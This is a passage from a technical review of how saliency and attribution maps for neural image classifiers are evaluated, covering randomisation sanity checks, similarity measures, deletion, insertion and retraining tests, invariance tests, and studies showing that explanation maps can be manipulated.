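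In causal terms, the task $T$ influences both the trained model $M_T$ and the images $x$ on which one computes the map $S$. To isolate the effect of training, one should average over several tasks to which the same image could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

where $M'$ is the random network. The 2018 tests amount to using only natural tasks.

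Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the right map and a random network's map should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether anything was missing. In another, most pictures held a digit and an added shape, and they trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks in all three tasks. In the espresso example, it marked only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one.

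This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it is weaker as a defence of the method. The comparisons are example pictures without similarity scores, and the reference network is either random throughout or not yet trained on the task. They don't show whether the maps depend on the upper layers, where the network combines its features into a decision. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a map should depend on the model. They conclude that this condition, tested carefully, may be too weak to tell methods apart, since both methods they tried met it.

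### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a disagreement between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP do badly on tests that randomise the network from the top down. Yet when Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each map scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell, the same methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They acknowledge that blurring patches is also an imperfect test, but they found reasons to distrust the randomisation scores.

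Randomising the top layers of a network $g(\phi(x))$ changes the upper part $g$ but leaves the lower part $\phi$ unchanged. If $\phi$ discards some property of the image, such as the colour of a wall, no $g$ can recover it. A faithful map must then attribute nothing to that property both before and after randomisation, which raises the similarity score.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose that the activations in one group $L$ are at least $K$ times as large as those in another group $S$, and that we draw new weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large group's total contribution to the next unit is positive, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is at most

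$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

With groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6%, so regions that strongly excite the lower layers will usually dominate the map whatever the new weights are.

Some architectures change even less. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map was correct to change very little, because the model had barely changed.

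These arguments explain why some similarity should remain after randomisation, but they don't account for every failure. The $z^+$ rule, for example, gives nearly the same map for different classes even in an intact network.

Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should change with the model's parameters. They advise using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

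### Similarity measures that reward noise

Their other objection is to the measures. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between two maps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero and the whole factor nearly vanishes. Since low similarity counts as success, a noisy method does well because it is noisy. Gradients of deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so this may account for part of their good results.

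The result of a randomisation test can depend heavily on how the maps are compared. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. The old and new maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG correlation of 0.99, so the method seemed insensitive to those layers, but their SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

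Smooth maps cause the opposite trouble. If every score in two maps lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine similarity is close to 1 even when they rank the pixels quite differently. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer and compared maps for 28 images:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
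| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE, which averages random masks | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top tenth by chance. Judged by cosine, RISE maps depend on the weights hardly at all, but their overlap is at that chance level. *qZACH-ViT* describes integrated gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all its measures, but the overlap column contradicts this.

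Comparing each map with the input can help show why maps from trained and randomised networks look alike. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network with integrated gradients, correlates the trained network's maps with the input and with maps from networks randomised under five seeds. If the trained and random maps both resemble the input, we would expect them to resemble each other.

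### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, try to repair the weight test. Their smooth version removes noise before comparing. It adds small random disturbances $\eta_i$ to the image, computes a map for each noisy copy, and compares the averages:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a(x + \eta_i; f),\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a(x + \eta_i; \hat f)\right)$$

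Here $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM and $\hat f$ is the randomised network. They randomise from the bottom up so that intact lower layers can't preserve the old pattern. They find that $N = 50$ copies are enough for stable results.

Smoothing raised SSIM most for the gradient methods and hardly changed it for guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, as expected if noise had improved the gradient methods' scores by lowering their SSIM. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer ResNet, so the noise that averaging removes explains roughly a tenth of the difference. Smoothing also has a drawback in principle, because it removes noise that is present in the maps people will see.

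The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into $B$ bins, lets $p_b$ be the fraction of scores in bin $b$, and computes the entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$\xi(a) = -\sum_{b=1}^B p_b \log p_b, \qquad q_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\xi(\hat a) - \xi(a)}{\xi(a)}$$

where $\hat a$ is the map for the fully randomised network. The reasoning is that a network that knows nothing should give a less orderly map, so a positive score is good. Suppose that 90% of a map's scores fall in one of four bins and 10% in another. Its entropy is 0.33. If randomising the network spreads the scores evenly over all four, the entropy becomes 1.39 and $q_{\text{eff}}$ is about 3.3. A method that outputs pure noise shows no rise and scores about zero.

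The rankings changed under the new test. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best across the networks and datasets, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP ranked slightly below random maps.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test is. A reliable test should give steady scores and rankings after slight changes to the image or the weights, and different ones after severe changes. They combined these requirements into a number from 0 to 1 and computed it for 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods. A repaired version scored highest every time, the efficient one in nine cases and the smooth one in seven. However, the winning scores were only 0.55 to 0.74, and some of the differences were within the margin of error.

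Entropy depends on how many pixels have each score and not on where those pixels are, which limits its use for testing whether a map follows a factor. If randomising the network moved all the attribution from the horse to the sky without changing how many pixels had each score, $q_{\text{eff}}$ would be zero.

Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass in the yes-or-no sense that Binder and colleagues recommend. Such a lenient test can identify a method that ignores the weights altogether, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the rest.

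### Maps for two labels on one image

One can also leave the model alone and change the label that the map is meant to explain. If a network gives "horse" its highest score and "donkey" its second highest, the maps for the two should presumably differ somewhere. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, take the 5% of pixels with the highest scores in each map and compute the fraction they share:

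$$F = \frac{|\text{top}_k(a^{\text{first}}) \cap \text{top}_k(a^{\text{second}})|}{k}$$

They sampled 1,000 images for each network and dataset, kept those that the network classified correctly, and used a Wilcoxon test to see whether the median overlap was significantly below 50%. Five of the six methods were Grad-CAM or variants of it. The sixth, CASE, is their own. On ImageNet the results were:

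| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| AblationCAM | no | yes | no | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ScoreCAM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Yes" means the overlap was significantly below half. So Grad-CAM, which passes the weight-randomisation test, often marks much the same pixels for two different labels; the two tests measure different kinds of sensitivity.

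The results depend on the layer as well as the method. DenseNet's good results came from its final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When Williamson and colleagues used the normalisation layer just after it, only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed.

CASE works by removing what the labels share. It computes the gradient $\gamma_u$ for the predicted class and the average gradient $\bar\gamma$ for the classes that the network most often confuses with it, then subtracts the part of $\gamma_u$ that points along $\bar\gamma$. If $e$ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of $\bar\gamma$, what remains is

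$$\gamma_u - (\gamma_u \cdot e)\,e$$

A method built this way should have low overlap almost by design, so its success in every overlap comparison is weak evidence of faithfulness. Williamson and colleagues separately measured how far the network's confidence fell when they removed the marked pixels. CASE was about level with the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet, but LayerCAM and ScoreCAM caused significantly larger drops on VGG.

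The 50% threshold is lenient, as they acknowledge. Two unrelated maps would share 5% of their top pixels, so noise passes easily. A method with a median overlap of 45% also passes, even though that is nine times the overlap expected by chance. A high overlap isn't always a fault, though. One of their example images has "valley" and "cliff" as its top two labels, and the same rock face could well be evidence for both.

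### Why a map can pass and still miss the factor

All these tests compare one map, or its entropy, with another, so they can't show whether a map highlights the place where the image changed. Suppose we take a method that passes and flip each of its maps from left to right. Rank correlation, cosine similarity, top-pixel overlap and entropy all stay the same, because every map has been rearranged in the same way. The flipped method would still pass, but when a watermark in the left corner raises the output, its maps would highlight the right corner. A paired test would detect this error, since the change in the map would fall outside the edited region.

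The tests also change too much at once to isolate a factor. Randomising the weights removes the network's use of the watermark, the horse, its legs and the grass together, so a map that follows the horse and never the watermark will still change. Switching the label from "horse" to "donkey" has a similar problem, because the two scores may differ due to many features, and if the watermark raises both equally, it may not contribute to the difference.

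A paired test can still use a random network as its control, in place of a network trained to ignore the watermark. The trained control better isolates reliance on the watermark, because a random network lacks everything the watermark-reliant network has learned, and even untrained filters can respond to a high-contrast watermark.

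## Tests that remove the marked pixels

If a map marks the pixels that drove the output, removing those pixels should change the output. The flipped maps that would pass the randomisation tests would usually fail a removal test, because removing the wrong corner leaves the pixels that drove the output in place.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two most common removal tests. Deletion has four steps:

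1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few with a fill, such as black, and record the probability of the class that the map explains.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first. A good map makes the class probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

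Suppose a picture has four pixels. The watermark adds 0.5 to the probability of "horse", the horse's head adds 0.3, its body adds 0.1 and the sky adds nothing. A pixel that is blacked out adds nothing. One map ranks the pixels watermark, head, body, sky, while a more plausible map ranks them head, body, watermark, sky.

| Pixels replaced or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
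| Deletion, watermark first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Deletion, horse first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Insertion, watermark first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Insertion, horse first | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.51 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the area in the first row:

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) \approx 0.24$$

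Both tests correctly give the better score to the map that puts the watermark first. They always agree when pixels contribute independently and the fill is the same, but they can disagree when a pixel's effect depends on other pixels. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it sees a whole horse (head and body) or a whole watermark (symbol and lettering), and 0 otherwise. The ranking head, body, symbol, lettering has an area of 0.625 on both tests, and the ranking head, symbol, body, lettering has an area of 0.375 on both. The first ranking is better on insertion, where a higher area is better, because it completes the horse sooner. The second is better on deletion, where a lower area is better, because it damages both the horse and the watermark sooner. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two tests also contradict each other on real networks.

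These tests check whether the ranking within one map predicts drops in the output, not whether the map changes with a factor. In the linear toy model, $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, suppose $x_1 = 1$ and the watermark's strength, $x_2$, rises from 0.7 in one photograph to 1 in another. The output rises from 4.1 to 5, but the watermark is the larger contributor in both photographs. Any map that ranks it first gets the best possible deletion score both times, even if the map doesn't change.

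### The choice of fill

Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image. They warn that if the test instead restores an oval region on a plain canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon.

With these fills, the paper's own method, RISE, beat Grad-CAM on ImageNet with ResNet-50. RISE's deletion area was 0.108 against Grad-CAM's 0.123 (lower is better), and its insertion area was 0.727 against 0.677 (higher is better). RISE makes its maps by blacking out random parts of the image and recording the model's output. This is close to what the deletion test does, so RISE was likely to have some advantage.

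*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) compares more than 15 attribution methods under several fills and finds that the deletion rankings change greatly with the fill. It traces this to a conflict that exists even in linear models. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, but adding random noise $\xi$ changes it by $w_i \xi$, which doesn't depend on the feature's original value. In its analysis, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are best for a zero fill, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best for uniform noise.

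For example, suppose a linear model has weights 2 and 3, and the feature values are 1 and 0.5. Setting each feature to zero changes the output by 2 and 1.5, so the first feature matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1 and 1.5 on average, so the second matters more. Both rankings are valid, but the first measures the effect of removing a feature and the second measures the effect of adding noise to it.

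Insertion rankings were much more stable in Picard and colleagues' experiments, but about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from anything in the training data, as measured by distance in the network's internal features. Methods that quickly made the image look normal again did well under any fill. With deletion, 80% of the score accumulated while the images were still fairly normal.

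None of the existing fills tested both removed information well and kept the image close to the training data. For most fills, the network confidently predicted a class from an image containing only the fill. The proposed replacement is an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer has zero activation. This improves the trade-off but requires a separate fill for each model.

### The off-distribution problem

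When removing the marked pixels lowers a network's output, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the damaged image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of strangeness by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

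Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is incomplete. They say that for a given trained model, the output clearly changed because the test replaced the features, and that a model trained on damaged inputs would be a different model. Their own objection is that a model's outputs on inputs unlike its training data depend on incidental details of training. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces each word with a mask token. The model never saw that token while training on the task, so its output for the token depends largely on its initial weights and training settings. Every removal score then depends on that output too, although readers expect the score to describe what the model learned from data.

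Their remedy is to add, for each text in a training batch, a copy with the same label and most of its words removed at random. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. In a separate test with random words missing, it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate. Unlike retraining for a test, this method produces the model that people would use and explain. It can't correct a test of a model already trained without such copies.

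Removal scores changed considerably for the models trained this way. One score, comprehensiveness, measures how far confidence falls when the most important words are removed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the best of many randomly chosen sets of words scored 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues explain that when removing words leaves off-distribution text, it is easier to find words whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme.

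Random search also beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons on the opposite test, which keeps only the most important words. Trying many removals and keeping the best can therefore produce a high score without an attribution method. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps directly for the insertion and deletion areas. The rerouting experiments showed that such optimisation can find pixels that produce a high output through different internal features.

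### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues developed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They rate a map as better when the new network's accuracy is lower. They made 540 altered datasets, including some for a reverse test that keeps the top pixels, and trained five networks on each.

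On ImageNet, with 90% of pixels removed, the results were:

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

All three standard methods did worse than random removal. The same was true on bird and food photographs, except that guided backpropagation sometimes did slightly better than random at low removal levels. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over those copies. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random.

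The new network isn't the one that the maps describe, so the test can penalise a correct map. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on the watermark, and a correct map marks only the watermark. After its removal, a new network can learn to recognise the horse, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems, the change of network and the redundant evidence (here, the horse). They recommend testing several removal levels because accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant evidence is gone.

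The artificial data that they used to validate ROAR shows another consequence of the change of model. Each example has 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label. With $z$ determining the label and $\eta$ a shared noise term, the features are

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

where $a$ is zero for the other 12 features and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining but stayed level with it. They conclude that retraining corrects an error.

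But those 12 features are suppressors, which a linear model can use to cancel the noise $\eta$. Removing them damages that model, while a retrained model can cancel the noise using the other four features alone. So the early drop partly reflects what the original model used. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, rather than what a particular function relies on.

Nielsen and colleagues also object that retraining evaluates a different model, and propose a test that neither removes pixels nor retrains. They repeatedly add a faint copy of the map to the image and track the fall in accuracy. The plain gradient did best, which is unsurprising because, for a sufficiently small change of a given size, the gradient is the direction that changes the output most. The test measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of removing a watermark.

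### Pixels with negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) trace some of ROAR's odd results to the sign of the attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes those with strongly negative scores last. These strongly negative pixels often contain part of the object.

Suppose "horse" and "donkey" start with equal scores and every other class has negligible probability. A patch of brown fur adds 1 to the horse score and 3 to the donkey score. This lowers the probability of "horse" from 50% to 12%, so a map of that probability correctly gives the fur a negative score. ROAR therefore leaves the fur in the picture, and a new network can use it to tell horses from cars.

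Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they squared the scores before ranking, which also removed strongly negative pixels early, all three standard methods did slightly better than random. This doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

Cai and colleagues recommend either ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores when removing them, or keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. They retrain only the model's final classification layer, to save time and stay closer to the original model. Their summary score is the average gap in accuracy between keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, integrated gradients scored 20.0, SmoothGrad 5.2 and the plain gradient −1.4. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 with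 ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with SwinT, a vision transformer. Adding noise along the integration path raised the SwinT score to 30.1.

They expected integrated gradients to do best on theoretical grounds, so they take its lead in the smaller experiments as support for the new tests. But the test replaced removed pixels with the same values that the method uses as its reference input, and Picard and colleagues' linear analysis predicts that this match alone would give the method an advantage. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and found little difference between the methods, although they retrained the whole network.

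### What the shape of the hole gives away

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another way for information to survive removal. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test blacks it out. A retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the black area. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map gets a bad score.

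To measure this leak on CIFAR-10, they trained a network on the masks alone, with no image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. In terms of mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another, what the damaged image $x'$ reveals about the class $C$ is

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

where $M$ is the mask. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels. If the fill is a fixed colour, the mask is easy to read off the image, so the last term is close to zero and the information in the mask counts in full.

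ROAD ("remove and debias") makes it hard to see which pixels were removed. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours have weight $\tfrac16$ each, and the four diagonal ones have weight $\tfrac1{12}$ each. If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel has brightness $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$ before the noise is added. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, ROAD solves for their values together.

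Filling the removed pixels by interpolation instead of with a fixed value made the rankings much more consistent. For eight methods, the rank correlation between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also affected the rankings less. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, reducing the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

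Testing without retraining also avoids the objection that the test evaluates a different model. But interpolation can undo the removal. If a map marks only scattered pixels of a watermark, interpolation replaces them with averages of the remaining watermark pixels, and much of the watermark reappears.

Consistent rankings can also share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

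The reason seems to be that blurring turns scattered pixels into solid patches, which remove more of an object. On a set of bird photographs, removing 90% of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 61.95% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 5.33%. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' large lead may come from the test's bias toward solid patches.

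Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which an uninformative map scores better than an informative one. The pixels are independent coin flips, and the first determines the label. Half the models use the wrong pixel, and each map correctly marks the pixel its model uses. Removing the marked pixel therefore often leaves the label readable. A fixed map that always marks the first pixel gives no information about the model, but removing that pixel destroys all information about the label, so the ROAR score improves.

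### How well the tests agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured the reliability of removal tests with statistics from psychological testing. They used a CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy, four attribution methods and an edge detector. Their main score averages the drop in the output over $L$ removal steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

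where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps and the angle brackets denote an average over images. One can remove the most important pixels first, and a larger drop is then better, or the least important first, and a smaller drop is better. With the same fill, removing the least important first passes through the same images as insertion, in reverse.

The two removal orders gave opposite rankings. Gradient times input and SHAP did well when the most important pixels were removed first and badly when the least important were. The edge detector was among the best when the least important pixels were removed first, although it doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it ranks large areas of plain colour as unimportant, and that replacing those with the average colour removes little information. They also think gradient times input and SHAP did badly in this order because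 the test first removed the pixels with the most negative scores instead of those with scores closest to zero.

The tests were also unreliable on individual images. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 if agreement is no better than chance, never exceeded 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, whose rank was easy to predict, the highest value was 0.37. An average over 10,000 images can therefore look precise but be a poor guide to which method is best for the next image.

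Replacing the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method ranked first. Another score is the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of replacing that pixel alone. This score's correlation with AOPC, when the most important pixels were removed first, ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the attribution method. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested only one network and one task, so these results show that such tests can be unreliable, but not that they always are.

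### A case from breast imaging

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how these choices affect a medical model. Their vision transformer classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested seven families of saliency method with four ways of removing patches, including attention masking, which makes the transformer skip a patch entirely. Smaller deletion areas are better:

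| Method | Black fill | Darkest value in the scan | White fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. With a black fill, every method scored about the same as random removal. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the fill, which was far darker than anything in the test scans and probably disrupted the model wherever it was placed. Attention masking separated the methods clearly. They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, although the same two methods ranked highest under all four replacements. The differences between those two were within the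 margin of error, so the changes in their order are weak evidence for this conclusion.

Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while raw attention gives one map for all classes. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage may therefore have come from being computed for a specific class.

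They also list granularity, the size of the pieces removed, as a choice that can affect the result, but they didn't vary it. They scored whole patches and removed 5% at a time, and a small lesion may occupy only part of a patch.

Another choice is whether to track the model's confidence in the class it predicted or in the correct one. The model misclassified 43% of the test scans. On those scans, removing the evidence for the wrong prediction can raise confidence in the correct diagnosis, so a test that tracked the correct class would give a faithful map of the prediction a bad score.

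## Changes that should leave the map alone

Some changes to an input shouldn't change the attributions. If slight noise leaves a classifier's output unchanged, the map should stay the same too (invariance). If a horse moves without changing the score, the map should move with it (equivariance). The BAM benchmark's input independence rate tests invariance using an added object that hardly affects the output.

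Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn the second requirement into a score. Let $G$ be a set of transformations, such as shifts, that never change the model's output. For each $g$ in $G$, they compare the map of the transformed image with the transformed map of the original:

$$\text{Equiv}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \cos\big(a(gx),\; g\,a(x)\big)$$

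They first tested networks designed to give the same output before and after the change, so any score below 1 comes from the attribution method. They proved that common gradient and occlusion methods pass for shifts if shifting doesn't change the reference input, such as a black image. Gradient SHAP, which uses random reference inputs, fails. In one example, a shifted picture of a T-shirt got exactly the same probability as the original but a clearly different map.

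The scores fell substantially for networks that were only approximately invariant. During training, one network's predictions stayed almost the same under rotations and reflections while its gradients lost their equivariance. This is possible because adding a tiny wiggle such as $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function barely changes its output but can change its slope by as much as 10.

### A constant added to every image

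*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* uses a change that provably has no effect on predictions. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes $z = w^\top x + b$. Add the same picture $m$ to every image, and change the unit's bias to $b' = b - w^\top m$. The unit then computes

$$z' = w^\top(x + m) + b - w^\top m = z$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the predictions and the gradients are the same. But gradient times input becomes

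$$(x + m) \odot \nabla f = x \odot \nabla f + m \odot \nabla f$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The map now includes a copy of $m$ weighted by the gradient. One can even choose $m$ to produce a desired map $s$ for a particular image, by setting $m = s/\nabla f - x$ wherever the gradient isn't zero. The experimenters did this with a hand-drawn cat, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the handwritten digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients.

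A black reference protects integrated gradients against a uniform shift but not against the cat shift. In that experiment, the black reference was a flat image set to the lowest pixel value in the shifted data, which no longer corresponds to the original black image. Adding the same shift $m$ to both the photograph $x$ and the reference $r$ removes the problem, because $(x + m) - (r + m) = x - r$. It is therefore safer to choose the reference before preprocessing and then preprocess it the same way as the image.

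The plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass because they depend only on the weights and on which units are active. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, since guided backpropagation passes even though it partly copies the image. SmoothGrad passes or fails along with the method it averages.

A paired test doesn't always remove the error. For gradient times input, the shift adds $m \odot (\nabla f(x^1) - \nabla f(x^0))$ to the change in the map. This term is zero in a linear model but not in a model whose gradient changes when the watermark appears.

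### Small changes that move the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed individual images too slightly for people to notice. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that changes the map most, keeps each pixel close to its original value, and accepts only images whose predicted label stays the same. On 512 ImageNet photographs, this greatly changed the maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, while the network's confidence hardly changed. For a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients maps were the hardest to change.

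Random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 8 (brightness usually runs from 0 to 255) also changed the maps. The old and new maps shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. The maps mostly kept their overall shape, so this measure makes the change seem larger than it would look to a person. The result still shows why a paired test needs a harmless edit as a control.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. Given a target map $t$, they search for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

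$$\|a(x') - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

where $f$ here stands for the outputs for all classes and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to penalise changes in them. They made one map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked six methods on VGG-16, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, with 100 images for each. The altered images produced maps close to the targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the typical change in the outputs was about 0.001.

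### Curvature and smoothing

The explanation that Dombrowski and colleagues give is geometric. All the images with the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker can move along the surface without changing the output. If the surface is nearly flat, the gradient keeps its direction, but if the surface bends sharply, a short move can turn the gradient a long way. If $n(x)$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby images $p$ and $q$ on the surface

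$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, q)$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest curvature. On a circle of radius 0.1, for example, moving 0.05 along the edge turns the perpendicular by 29 degrees. On a circle of radius 10, the same move turns it by 0.3 degrees.

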